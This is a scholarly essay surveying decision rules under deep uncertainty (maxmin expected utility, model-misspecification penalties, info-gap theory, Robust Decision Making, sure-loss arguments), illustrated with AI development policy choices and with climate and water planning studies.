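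When the choice does affect the probabilities, the condition is much harder to use. Ben-Haim's formal definition of coherence requires, in part, that one option be more likely than the other to meet the requirement, and the rest of the definition ensures that the same option is more robust. A strategist therefore can't check the condition directly without knowing which option is more likely to succeed, which is what she wanted to learn from the theorem. She can sometimes check it indirectly, as in the budget example, if she knows enough about the shape of the distributions.

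Ben-Haim answers that competition can serve as the check. A foraging animal has to find enough food to survive until its next outing, and animals whose habits happen to match the true probabilities will outlive the others, without understanding why. This might explain why satisficing is common in nature. A similar process could help an AI agent that trains over many trials, but it can't correct a strategist who sets AI policy only once.

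The theorem also becomes less useful as the number of unknowns grows. Sniedovich quotes Lior Davidovitch, who concluded in a doctoral thesis from Ben-Haim's department that strong theorems of this kind should be "very rare" when the uncertainty has several dimensions. Ben-Haim also cites Davidovitch on how strict the conditions must be. He can sometimes combine several unknowns into one, for instance by adding the returns on all of an investor's assets.

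That does not help in the policy example, where the three probabilities can vary in two independent ways. At a requirement of 50, fast development is slightly more robust than staged development but meets the requirement in only half as many cases.

Where no theorem applies, Ben-Haim (2016), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences*, defends choosing the more robust option as common sense. He quotes John Locke on the man who sits still and perishes rather than use his legs, because he has no wings to fly. He concedes that this argument is intuitive, not deductive. It is a fair argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't count against a strategist who acts on a rough prior.

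## Worst-case rules over a set of probability models

A strategist who acts on a rough prior may be unable to explain why her prior is better than someone else's. Economists have developed rules for this situation that still use probabilities. The strategist either holds several priors at once or holds one she does not fully trust, and she chooses the option with the highest expected value under the probabilities least favorable to it.

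### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the best-known of these rules its axioms in 1989. The decider has a credal set $C$, which is a set of probability distributions that she holds together in place of a single prior. She calculates the expected utility of each option under every distribution $p$ in the set, and values the option at the lowest result:

$$V(a)=\min_{p\in C}\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

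She then takes the option with the highest $V$. This rule, called maxmin expected utility, accounts for the choices Ellsberg found. Suppose she thinks Ellsberg's urn could hold anywhere from 10 to 50 black balls. In the worst case for each bet, black wins only one time in nine, and red or yellow only four times in nine, so in both choices she takes the bet whose chance of winning she knows. She doesn't have to imagine an urn with no black balls, which fits Ellsberg's remark that his subjects did not expect the worst.

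To allow such choices, Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the independence axiom. They kept it for mixtures with a guaranteed outcome, and added an axiom under which hedging between two equally good options is never worse than choosing either one. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between betting on black and betting on yellow has a one in three chance of winning, however the urn is split between black and yellow. A Bayesian who is indifferent between the two bets is also indifferent to tossing the coin, but a maxmin decider prefers the coin toss to either bet.

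Suppose the strategist's credal set contains the probabilities of the optimist, the pessimist and the expert who considers each world equally likely. The lowest expected scores are then 24 for fast development, 36 for staged development and 40.75 for the long pause, so she chooses the long pause. Adding ten more optimists to the set would not change her choice. Without the pessimist, the lowest scores would be 40, 53.3 and 40.75, and she would choose staged development. She would also choose it if the pessimist shifted just eight percentage points of probability from the world without warnings to the world with them.

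The choice of set therefore matters greatly, and the theory gives little guidance on it. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set from a person's preferences, so it need not correspond to any body of evidence. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead take the set as given; it might be the climate models available to a government. AI strategists have no comparable stock of tested models. They can leave out forecasts they find implausible, but they must then judge which forecasts are likely to be right, and that judgement may determine the policy.

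### A penalty for departing from one model

Hansen and Sargent wanted to bring back a concern that they found in Knight and thought Savage's axioms had removed, that a decider's own model may be wrong. They adapted a method from control engineering. The decider starts from one reference model $q$ and imagines a malevolent opponent who can replace it with any other distribution $p$, but at a price. The value of an option is

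$$V_\lambda(a)=\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)+\lambda\,R(p\,\|\,q)\Big\},\qquad R(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

$R(p\,\|\,q)$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far $p$ departs from $q$ and is zero when the two are the same. The parameter $\lambda$ is the opponent's penalty, in units of utility, for each unit of departure. The more the decider fears that her model is wrong, the lower she sets $\lambda$, which lets the opponent move further from the model.

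The minimum has a simple formula:

$$V_\lambda(a)=-\lambda\ln\sum_s q(s)\,e^{-u(a,s)/\lambda}$$

Take the optimist's probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% as the reference model and set $\lambda$ at 20. Fast development scores 100, 20 and 0 in the three worlds, so its value is

$$-20\,\ln\big(0.8e^{-5}+0.15e^{-1}+0.05\big)\approx 44$$

The opponent's best move here is to change the probabilities to about 5%, 50% and 45%. This lowers the expected score from 83 to about 15, and the penalty adds back about 29.

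| $\lambda$ | Fast development | Staged development | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | **83** | 75 | 40.75 |
| 100 | **76.1** | 73.6 | 40.7 |
| 20 | 44.0 | **60.1** | 40.7 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 25.0 | **40.5** |
| Close to zero | 0 | 10 | **40** |

With full trust, the rule is ordinary expected utility. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes maximin, provided the reference model gives every world some probability. Staged development is the best policy when $\lambda$ is between about 10 and 71. The optimist, whom none of the revised plans could persuade, would therefore accept even the original staged plan without changing her probabilities if she moderately distrusted them.

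A Bayesian may object that the formula seems to count the strategist's caution twice. It ranks the policies exactly as expected utility would if each score $u$ were replaced by $-e^{-u/\lambda}$, which is what a more risk-averse person would use, but the scores already include her caution about disaster. The usual defence is that the extra caution applies only where she doubts the probabilities, so she would still evaluate a bet on a fair coin by ordinary expected utility.

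### When all the models are approximations

A decider may have several models and believe that none of them is correct. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues provide a rule for this case. They call the models she has substantive reasons to consider "structured", and write $Q$ for the set of them. All other distributions are "unstructured", and she uses them only to test how badly an option might do if her models are wrong. The value of an option is

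$$V(a)=\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)+\lambda\,\min_{q\in Q}R(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

The opponent's penalty now depends on the distance from $p$ to the nearest structured model. If $\lambda$ is infinite, the decider considers only the structured models, and the rule becomes maxmin expected utility. If $Q$ contains one model, the rule becomes Hansen and Sargent's. If both conditions hold, it becomes expected utility.

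The rule can be applied in two stages. The strategist first calculates the penalised value of each policy under each model. With $\lambda$ at 20, the three experts' models give these values:

| Reference model | Fast development | Staged development | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 44.0 | 60.1 | 40.7 |
| Equal probabilities | 15.6 | 30.4 | 41.5 |
| Pessimist | 7.9 | 19.7 | 40.9 |

Staged development now beats fast development under all three models. The optimist disagreed with the other two about this when everyone trusted their own probabilities. People who all distrust their models can therefore agree even when their forecasts remain far apart, although these three still disagree about whether to pause.

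In the second stage she takes the lowest value in each column, which again favours the pause. This step relies on the caution axiom, under which a person prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain option unless every model favours the uncertain one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider dropping this axiom. The strategist could then, for example, average each column, weighting each model by how likely it is to be the best approximation. With equal weights the pause still wins at $\lambda=20$, by 41.0 to 36.7 for staged development, but at $\lambda=50$ staged development wins by 47.2 to 41.1. She may also distrust the weights. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) treats this separately from distrust of the models.

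None of this helps with a world that every model leaves out. Relative entropy is infinite if $p$ gives some probability to a world that $q$ rules out, so the opponent can never choose such a $p$. If no expert has considered that a rival country might build dangerous systems during a pause, that possibility has no effect on the pause's value, however low $\lambda$ is. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues can drop the axiom that causes this and use a different measure of distance, but that helps only with worlds somebody has listed.

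### How much distrust is reasonable

Few people have a sense of whether $\lambda$ should be 20 or 70, so it is easier to consider the probabilities that the imagined opponent would choose. At $\lambda=70$, where staged development is just ahead of fast development, the opponent's probabilities against fast development are 54%, 32% and 14%. If the optimist finds these a believable alternative to her own, she has a reason to switch. At $\lambda=10$, where the pause is just ahead, the opponent's probabilities against staged development put 98% on the world without warnings. She would have to distrust her model very deeply to pause on these grounds.

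Economists with long records of data can also check whether the data would have exposed the opponent's model as false, and rule it out if so. The AI strategist has no such record. An agent that acts many times does have one, and Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, sets out how its distrust should change as the record grows. The agent updates its prior over the structured models by Bayes's rule. After $t$ observations it also sets

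$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t}=\frac{L_t}{c\,t}$$

where $L_t$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best unstructured model than under the best structured one. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the agent reacts. If one of its models is right, the average $L_t/t$ goes to zero and so does the distrust. If they are all wrong, the distrust settles at a level that reflects how badly the best one fits.

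Lanzani uses a coin example to show why an ordinary Bayesian needs a rule like this. The agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. It considers two models, in which the chance of heads is 90% or 40%, but the true chance is 60%. The data fit the 40% model better, so a Bayesian becomes increasingly confident in it and keeps betting on tails, losing 0.2 per round on average. Under Lanzani's rule with $c$ below 0.2, the agent would notice the poor fit and eventually stay out.

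He proves that, for a suitable $c$, the rule has two properties. The agent's long-run average is never much below what it could have guaranteed itself, and if one of its models is almost exactly right, it does almost as well as if it had known the truth. In some problems, any rule that is systematically more lenient or more demanding about how well the models fit lacks one of these properties. A misspecified agent ends up behaving like the Bayesian with the coin if it is too lenient, and following a worst-case rule if it is too demanding.

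The proof requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and the right $c$ depends on the problem. The agent may also cycle between cautious and aggressive policies. Lanzani's example is a central bank that follows a conservative policy, finds that its models predict the results well, grows confident and tries something more aggressive, which the models predict badly. A central bank can usually recover from that, but an AI agent that gained confidence on routine tasks and then took an irreversible action might not, and good long-run averages would not make up for the harm. Infra-Bayesianism and robust Markov decision processes apply worst-case reasoning to agents in other ways.

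### The costs of guarding against the worst

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he accepts that regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing "horrific harm" within 50 years is 10% or 60%. He also rejects the common complaint that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because the complaint assumes the probabilities are available. His objections to maximin concern what is lost by following it.

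Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin sensible under three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein replies that when all four conditions hold, the advice is close to trivial, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. With AI, the second condition fails because eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate what he calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety.

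Precautions can also use up resources needed elsewhere. Sunstein imagines a society facing up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser but still very serious hazards, some 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the lesser hazards. A precaution may also create new dangers whose probabilities are equally unknown, as a pause in AI development might if rival laboratories kept building advanced systems.

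Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, takes the opposite view and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin. Tokson, also a legal scholar, argues that experts' estimates of extinction risk have a basis, because people can estimate the probability of each step towards extinction from precedents, such as existing misaligned systems and the species humans have wiped out, and multiply those probabilities. But then Rawls's first condition fails, and the strategist could calculate expected values instead. Tokson also supported California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models, a far milder measure than anything maximin would recommend.

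Tokson and Sunstein are closer in practice than their theories suggest. Tokson grants that regulation would be unjustified if its likely costs exceeded the harm it prevents. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

For less extreme cases, Sunstein suggests comparing how much worse the riskier option's worst case is with how much the safer option gives up. He also favours maximising overall benefit while keeping outcomes above a floor, which most people chose in experiments about how to distribute income. To see which rules ignore large benefits, suppose fast development scored 1,000 instead of 100 in the world where alignment is easy.

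| Rule | Choice with the original scores | Choice if fast development could score 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin over the three worlds | Pause | Pause |
| Penalised value, optimist's model, $\lambda=20$ | Staged | Staged |
| Highest expected score (optimist's prior) with no score below 10 | Staged | Staged |
| Maxmin expected utility over the three experts | Pause | Fast |
| Minimax regret | Staged | Fast |
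| Expected utility, equal probabilities | Staged | Fast |

The objection does not apply to maxmin expected utility here, because even the pessimist gives the easy world a 20% chance, so a large enough benefit there raises the policy's value under every prior. It does apply to the penalised rule at $\lambda=20$, where the extra 900 points add only one point to the value of fast development because the opponent moves almost all the probability out of the easy world. A strategist who worries about missing very large benefits would need a higher $\lambda$. The objection also applies to Sunstein's floor, which excludes fast development whatever its benefits. None of the rules accounts for new dangers unless someone adds them to the table.

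### The worst outcome may not be extinction

People who recommend caution about AI usually assume that caution favours human survival. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it might do the reverse. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a risk-averse person gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. With three outcomes ranked from worst ($u_1$) to best ($u_3$), the value of an option is

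$$u_1+R(p_2+p_3)\,(u_2-u_1)+R(p_3)\,(u_3-u_2)$$

where $R$ is now a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk, and has nothing to do with relative entropy. Each improvement on the worst outcome counts according to the probability of getting at least that much, after $R$ has transformed it. If $R(x)=x$, this is expected utility. If $R(x)=x^{1.5}$, a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of nothing is worth about 35, which is fairly ordinary caution.

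Pettigrew considers four futures. Humanity might have a billion very happy years, worth $10^{19}$ happy years of individual life, or a billion miserable ones, worth $-10^{19}$. The other two futures, a middling one and extinction within a century, are worth almost nothing by comparison. He gives the long happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the long miserable one 1 in 10 million. Under expected utility, a donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy life-years.

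With $R(x)=x^{1.5}$, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, although it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the donation does more harm than good. A donation that hastened a painless extinction would be better than both this donation and doing nothing.

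He adds that people who choose for a group should lean towards the preferences of its more cautious members. For example, a climber leading a roped group of eight should turn back if three of them would rather not risk the summit. By that standard, even someone who doesn't mind risk might have to favour extinction when choosing for everyone else.

The result holds under large changes to the chance of extinction, and including artificial minds strengthens it, because they could suffer too. It is more sensitive to the value of a good future. With the exponent at 1.5, the conclusion reverses if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. With the exponent at 1.6, it holds even after an eightfold increase. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He says that many readers will think the argument refutes the values he started from, and that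 he does not know what to conclude.

Maxmin expected utility has the same problem if the credal set includes a prior on which the miserable future is likelier than the happy one, and plain maximin would favour certain extinction over any chance of lasting misery. Even minimax regret rates certain extinction and a long future of unknown quality almost equally. Expected utility avoids the problem on Pettigrew's numbers, but only because he made the happy future so much likelier. A satisficing rule avoids it if the requirement is survival. The problem doesn't arise in the policy table because no outcome scores lower than disaster, which scores 0. A strategist who thinks AI could cause something worse than extinction should add that outcome to the table, with a negative score, before using any rule that gives extra weight to the worst case.

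## Do robustness methods rely on hidden probabilities?

Worst-case rules openly give extra weight to bad outcomes. Robust Decision Making is supposed to avoid weighting futures, because the parties cannot agree on how likely each one is. Yet its analysts often compare strategies by the share of futures in which each succeeds, and that share depends on which futures they include in the sample. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the rule behind this practice, which they call robust satisficing. It favors the option that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They ask whether the rule's appeal depends on an unstated probability measure, and why we should count the cases where an option is good enough instead of those where it is best.

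### What a count of futures assumes

Suppose an analyst tests a plan for AI development in 1,000 futures. In 600 of them, dangerous systems give some warning before they fail, and the plan succeeds in 90% of these. In the other 400 there is no warning, and the plan succeeds in 40%. Overall, it succeeds in 700 futures, or 70%. A rival plan succeeds in 65% of both kinds, so it looks less robust. But if the analyst had run 400 futures with warnings and 600 without, the first plan would have succeeded in only 60%, and the rival would have looked more robust.

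If $w$ is the share of futures with warnings, the first plan's success rate is

$$0.9w+0.4(1-w)$$

This is the expected-value formula, with success worth 1, failure worth 0 and $w$ in place of a probability. The first plan ranks higher whenever $w$ is above 50%. An analyst who ranks the plans by counting in effect judges whether warnings are more likely than not.

Sampling futures evenly does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which quantity the analyst samples evenly. Suppose AI capabilities take between 3 and 12 months to double. If the analyst spreads the futures evenly over doubling times, a third of them have a doubling time under six months, but if she spreads them evenly over the number of doublings per year, from one to four, two thirds do. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, uses this kind of example against Bayesians who express ignorance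 by spreading probability evenly. The objection applies equally to spreading futures evenly.

This is less surprising given the method's history. Lempert has described robust satisficing as inspired by a rule that M. K. Starr proposed in 1966. Under that rule, the decider considers every possible set of probabilities, gives each set equal weight and picks the option that is best under the most sets. In 1972 Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-run plans it left open. They noted that this was the same as treating all the plans as equally probable and scoring each one 1 or 0.

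One defence is to count over probability distributions instead of futures. Savage objected to this too. A strategist who gives equal weight to two priors, one with a 10% risk of disaster and the other with a 50% risk, seems to assign disaster a probability of 30% after all. Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the priors is correct. Some philosophers, such as James Joyce, think the right response to vague evidence is a whole set of priors with no single correct member, in which case the weights work more like votes. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, since RDM's developers often call the probabilities "unknown", as though there were true ones to find. The defence also fails when the strategist counts over futures, because exactly one future will happen, and they think the charge of smuggling in probabilities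 is then "harder to evade".

They seem right about rankings based on counts, but much of RDM does not need the counts. For example, an analyst can find that a water plan fails in the model when three conditions coincide, and this finding holds whatever share of the sample meets those conditions. Counting also causes no problem if one plan fails only in futures where the other fails too, because its success rate is then at least as high under any sampling. In other cases, the analyst can report the value of $w$ at which the ranking changes. Robalino and Lempert did something similar in 2000 when they compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus technology subsidies. They mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from the textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better when both probabilities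 were moderate or high.

### Why settle for good enough?

The usual argument for satisficing, from Herbert Simon, is that people who search through options one at a time save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. This argument doesn't justify robust satisficing, which compares strategies that have all already been identified.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better argument in the theory of voting. They treat each prior in a credal set as a voter. Starr's rule is plurality voting, in which everyone votes for a single favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, in which everyone votes for all the options they find acceptable. Suppose 60% of the priors favour staged development and 40% favour a long pause, so staged development wins under plurality voting. If someone then splits it into two versions with slightly different stopping rules, and its supporters divide equally between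 them, the pause wins by 40% to 30% and 30%. Under approval voting, the split should make little difference, because most priors that approve of one version will approve of the other. Since anyone can divide a policy into any number of versions, a good rule's choice between policies should not depend on how they are divided.

The argument requires a fixed standard of what is good enough. RDM analysts usually look for low regret instead, and regret depends on which other options are available. RAND's researchers defended the use of regret by arguing that leaders want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against vote-splitting matters much more than this. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would still be a catastrophe, even though nobody would have anything to regret.

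They don't reach a firm conclusion about the rule as a whole. They think the strongest remaining obstacle is that approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than some other method that needs no threshold.

### Wald's theorem and the prior behind a choice

Bayesians have a more general reason to suspect hidden probabilities. In Wald's decision theory, a decision rule specifies what to do after each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The complete class theorem, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) describes it, connects admissible rules with priors. If the number of possible states is finite, every admissible rule maximises expected utility under some prior. If it is infinite, every admissible rule is a limit of such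 Bayes rules, but only under further technical conditions, and some of these limits are not admissible.

A graph shows the idea of the proof when there are two states. Each option is a point, with its score in one state on the horizontal axis and its score in the other on the vertical axis. Lotteries between the options fill in the area between the points. An admissible option lies on the upper right edge of this area, so a straight line can touch the area there without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the ratio of the two probabilities under which that option is best.

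Maximin chose the pause from the original three policies. Expected value also favours the pause under the pessimist's prior and infinitely many others, but all of these priors put at least 45% on the world without warnings. The strategist is therefore acting like a Bayesian who thinks a silent failure is about as likely as not. If she would be unwilling to defend that probability in public, she should at least explain why she is following a policy that fits it.

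But the theorem doesn't show that she believes the figure, and she may have no view on it. Her choice also doesn't single out one prior. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* identifies admissible estimators that are optimal under uncountably many priors. And she might not have been able to find a suitable prior first and derive the policy from it. It is often easier to work backwards from the choice, as the last paragraph did.

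The theorem also counts lotteries as options, which can make a large difference. If the options include the crash programme of defences from the first example, which scores 0, 0 and 100 in the three worlds, maximin and minimax regret both choose the pause, yet no prior supports it. A lottery with a 65% chance of staged development and a 35% chance of the crash programme has average scores of 52, 45.5 and 41.5, which beat the pause's 40, 45 and 40 in every world. So whatever the probabilities are, either staged development or the crash programme has a higher expected score than the pause. The strategist might answer that governments do not draw lots for AI policy, and that the lottery would leave her with a policy that scores 10 or 0 in its worst world. In this case she disagrees with every Bayesian, and no unstated prior can explain her choice.

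### Changing the plan halfway

Bayesians also argue that people who depart from their rules can be led into a sure loss. In the simplest case, someone pays \$60 for a ticket worth \$100 if it rains and another \$60 for a ticket worth \$100 if it doesn't, and is certain to lose \$20. A cautious person with a credal set avoids this loss because she values each ticket at its worst case and pays little for either. A sure loss is harder for her to avoid when she receives new information.

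*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how, using Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The decider follows maxmin expected utility and cares only about money. She can take a free fixed ticket that pays \$100 if the ball is red or yellow, or buy a flexible ticket for \$1. The flexible ticket also pays \$100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, she is told so and then bets on red or black for the same prize.

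| Choice | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ticket | \$100 | \$0 | \$100 |
| Flexible ticket, then black (her plan) | −\$1 | \$99 | \$99 |
| Flexible ticket, then red (what she does) | \$99 | −\$1 | \$99 |

The fixed ticket is worth \$33.33 to her, because in the worst case all 60 unknown balls are black. If she buys the flexible ticket and then bets on black, she has a known two-thirds chance of winning, so that plan is worth \$66.67 less the fee, and she buys the ticket. If she then hears that the ball is not yellow, she updates each of her priors separately by Bayes's rule. The chance of red is now between one third and 100%, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. Red has the better worst case, so she drops her plan and bets on red. She ends up with the fixed ticket's payoffs minus \$1, whichever colour comes up.

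If she foresees the switch and is offered a straight bet on black or yellow, she would pay up to \$33 not to hear whether the ball is yellow before she commits herself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed. They are deliberately using Gilboa's own test of rationality against his theory.

Economists have proposed several solutions. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the set of priors. For any two priors in the set, it must also contain the prior that combines the first's probability for a piece of news with the second's beliefs after that news. This prevents reversals, but in the urn example she would have to allow for as few as 10 red balls and as many as 90, although she knows there are 30. She would also stop preferring a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, which is one of the two preferences Ellsberg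 found. Her original set already meets the condition if the news is only whether the ball is red, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should give advice whatever news arrives.

She could keep to her plan, but they argue that money she has already spent will then affect her choice. Suppose she can buy the yellow prize separately, before she hears whether the ball is yellow. If the price is below \$33, she buys it and later bets on black. If the price is higher, she does not buy it and later bets on red. Once she knows the ball is not yellow, the two situations differ only in a payment she cannot recover and a prize she can no longer win. Economists teach students to ignore both, but people who agree on signposts in advance also rely on one another to keep to a plan when it no longer looks attractive.

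Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the decider consistent by changing how she updates. When the news arrives, she discards the priors that would make her reverse her choice. In this example, those are the priors with 15 or fewer black balls, and without them black has the better worst case. But she would have kept those priors if she had not bought the yellow prize, so her beliefs about the urn now depend on her purchases as well as on the evidence. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of AI agents, has a related feature.

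Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that ambiguity aversion is usually a habit that makes sense when an opponent may have rigged the odds, misapplied to situations where nobody can. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 96% of the people who could correctly combine the probabilities in a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This counts against the view that Ellsberg's choices reflect the considered judgement of careful people, although Savage made those choices himself and certainly knew how to combine probabilities.

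### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga reverses the sure-loss argument by describing someone who turns down a sure gain. Her evidence about whether it will rain tomorrow is so vague that her probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Elga offers her bet A, which loses \$10 if it rains and wins \$15 if it doesn't, and immediately afterwards bet B, which wins \$15 if it rains and loses \$10 if it doesn't. She knows in advance that both are coming, learns nothing in between and cares only about money. Taking both bets gains \$5 for certain, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Yet bet A alone has an expected value anywhere from −\$5 to \$12.50, and bet B alone anywhere from −\$7.50 to \$10, so many rules for imprecise probabilities let her refuse each bet in turn.

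Elga considers ways of forbidding this and rejects them all. If she bets by the midpoint of her range, 45%, she gains little by having a range. If refusing A narrows her range so that she will accept B, she has changed her mind about the weather without new evidence. If refusing A commits her to accepting B, she must accept B because of a past refusal that doesn't affect what B pays. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact probabilities, though he does not claim that the evidence always determines which ones.

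Chandler answers that the argument does not apply to an agent who uses maxmin expected utility and foresees her own later choice. If the agent refuses A, she will also refuse B, because its worst-case expected value is −\$7.50, and so she will gain nothing. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because adding it turns a worst case of −\$5 into a certain \$5. Knowing this, she accepts A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes the point, but notes that the same rule can make people pay to avoid information, as the urn decider would. Chandler also proves that more permissive rules, such as allowing any option that is best under at least one prior, can still lead the agent to refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue against Elga that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable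 sequences of decisions.

### What each side must concede

An RDM analyst who recommends a strategy because it succeeds in more futures has to justify how she sampled those futures. She can't defend the ranking by saying that she assigned no probabilities. People who choose by the worst case over a set of priors have to accept paying for reversals, avoiding information, or letting past purchases influence present bets when new information arrives. None of the proposed repairs combines Ellsberg's choices, updating on the evidence alone, and consistent plans.

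Bayesians cannot claim that every robust choice relies on a hidden prior, since the pause had none once the crash programme was available. Consistency also prevents fewer losses than the sure-loss arguments suggest. The urn decider wastes \$1, while the Bayesian in Lanzani's coin example keeps losing despite being consistent throughout. In *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves grant that Bayesian method does not answer basic questions such as what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

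How much the sure-loss arguments should worry a decision-maker depends on who else is involved. An AI agent that trades with other programs thousands of times a day may well meet one that has learned to offer it a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. A strategist deciding on a pause faces no such opponent, but she will receive news and revise her policy, so she could still make sacrifices to keep a plan flexible and then abandon the part that justified them.

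## Do the methods recommend different choices? Evidence from climate and water planning

The theoretical faults of each method matter less to a strategist if every method would lead her to the same decision. Climate and water researchers have tested whether the methods agree by running several of them on one problem. Jim Hall, who had written about info-gap theory with Ben-Haim, and Robert Lempert, who had helped develop RDM, worked with colleagues to compare these two main robustness methods in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). They applied both to paths for greenhouse gas emissions and found that the recommendations were "similar but not identical".

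### RDM and info-gap theory on the same emission paths

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) examines how fast to cut emissions if warming might trigger an abrupt change in the climate. It uses a version of DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's simple model of the world economy and climate, in which a planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the later damage from warming. This version adds a possible shutdown of the ocean circulation that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. If CO2 passes a critical level, the circulation stops for good, and the world then loses part of its output every year.

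McInerney and colleagues varied four quantities:

| Uncertain quantity | Values tested | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run warming if CO2 doubles | 11 | 1.0 to 9.4 °C |
| Initial fall in emissions per dollar of output | 11 | 4% to 11% a decade |
| Loss of world output if the circulation stops | 11 | 0.001% to 6.9% |
| Whether warming can stop the circulation at all | 2 | Yes or no, equally likely |

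Together these make $11\times11\times11\times2=2{,}662$ futures. The draft of Hall and colleagues' comparison tested four emission strategies across the same number.

Hall and colleagues identify three differences between the methods: the order of the steps, the treatment of gains and losses, and the use of imprecise probabilities. Each could change a recommendation, as an invented example shows. Suppose moderate emission cuts score 90 if there is no climate threshold and 40 if there is one, while deep cuts score 75 and 65 respectively.

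An RDM analyst first runs both policies with and without the threshold, sees that moderate cuts do badly only if it exists, and then considers probabilities. If the threshold has a probability $p$ of existing, the expected scores are $90-50p$ for moderate cuts and $75-10p$ for deep cuts, so moderate cuts score higher when $p$ is below 37.5%. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 35% can therefore agree on moderate cuts without agreeing on the probability.

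An info-gap analyst starts with a best estimate of $p$, say 20%, and a minimum acceptable expected score. If the minimum is 70, moderate cuts meet it until $p$ reaches 40% and deep cuts until $p$ reaches 50%, so she recommends deep cuts. If the minimum is 74, deep cuts fall short even when $p$ is 20%, so she recommends moderate cuts.

She also considers lucky results separately, through the opportuneness function. An analyst who uses regret considers lucky and unlucky results together, because a missed gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. Deep cuts have a regret of 15 if there is no threshold, and moderate cuts have a regret of 25 if there is one. An RDM analyst who minimised the largest regret would therefore recommend deep cuts, although moderate cuts have the higher expected score under every expert's estimate.

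Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, objected that the draft worked outward from an estimate when, with only four strategies and 2,662 futures, the team could easily have checked every strategy in every future. He also said he could not reproduce the results because the draft did not specify the function that scored the strategies. A full check was feasible, but RDM examines the whole set of futures and led to similar recommendations, which suggests that info-gap theory's narrower search did little harm on this problem.

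The agreement is fairly loose, though. According to the draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both summarise trade-offs for people to judge. Sniedovich thought this contradicted Ben-Haim's instruction to choose the most robust option. The same researchers also chose the model, strategies and futures for both methods, and two separate teams might well have disagreed more.

### How much average performance robustness costs

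McInerney and colleagues used their 2,662 futures to compare expected utility with two rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under the first, the planner maximises

$$\beta\,E[W]+(1-\beta)\,E[W_{0.01}]$$

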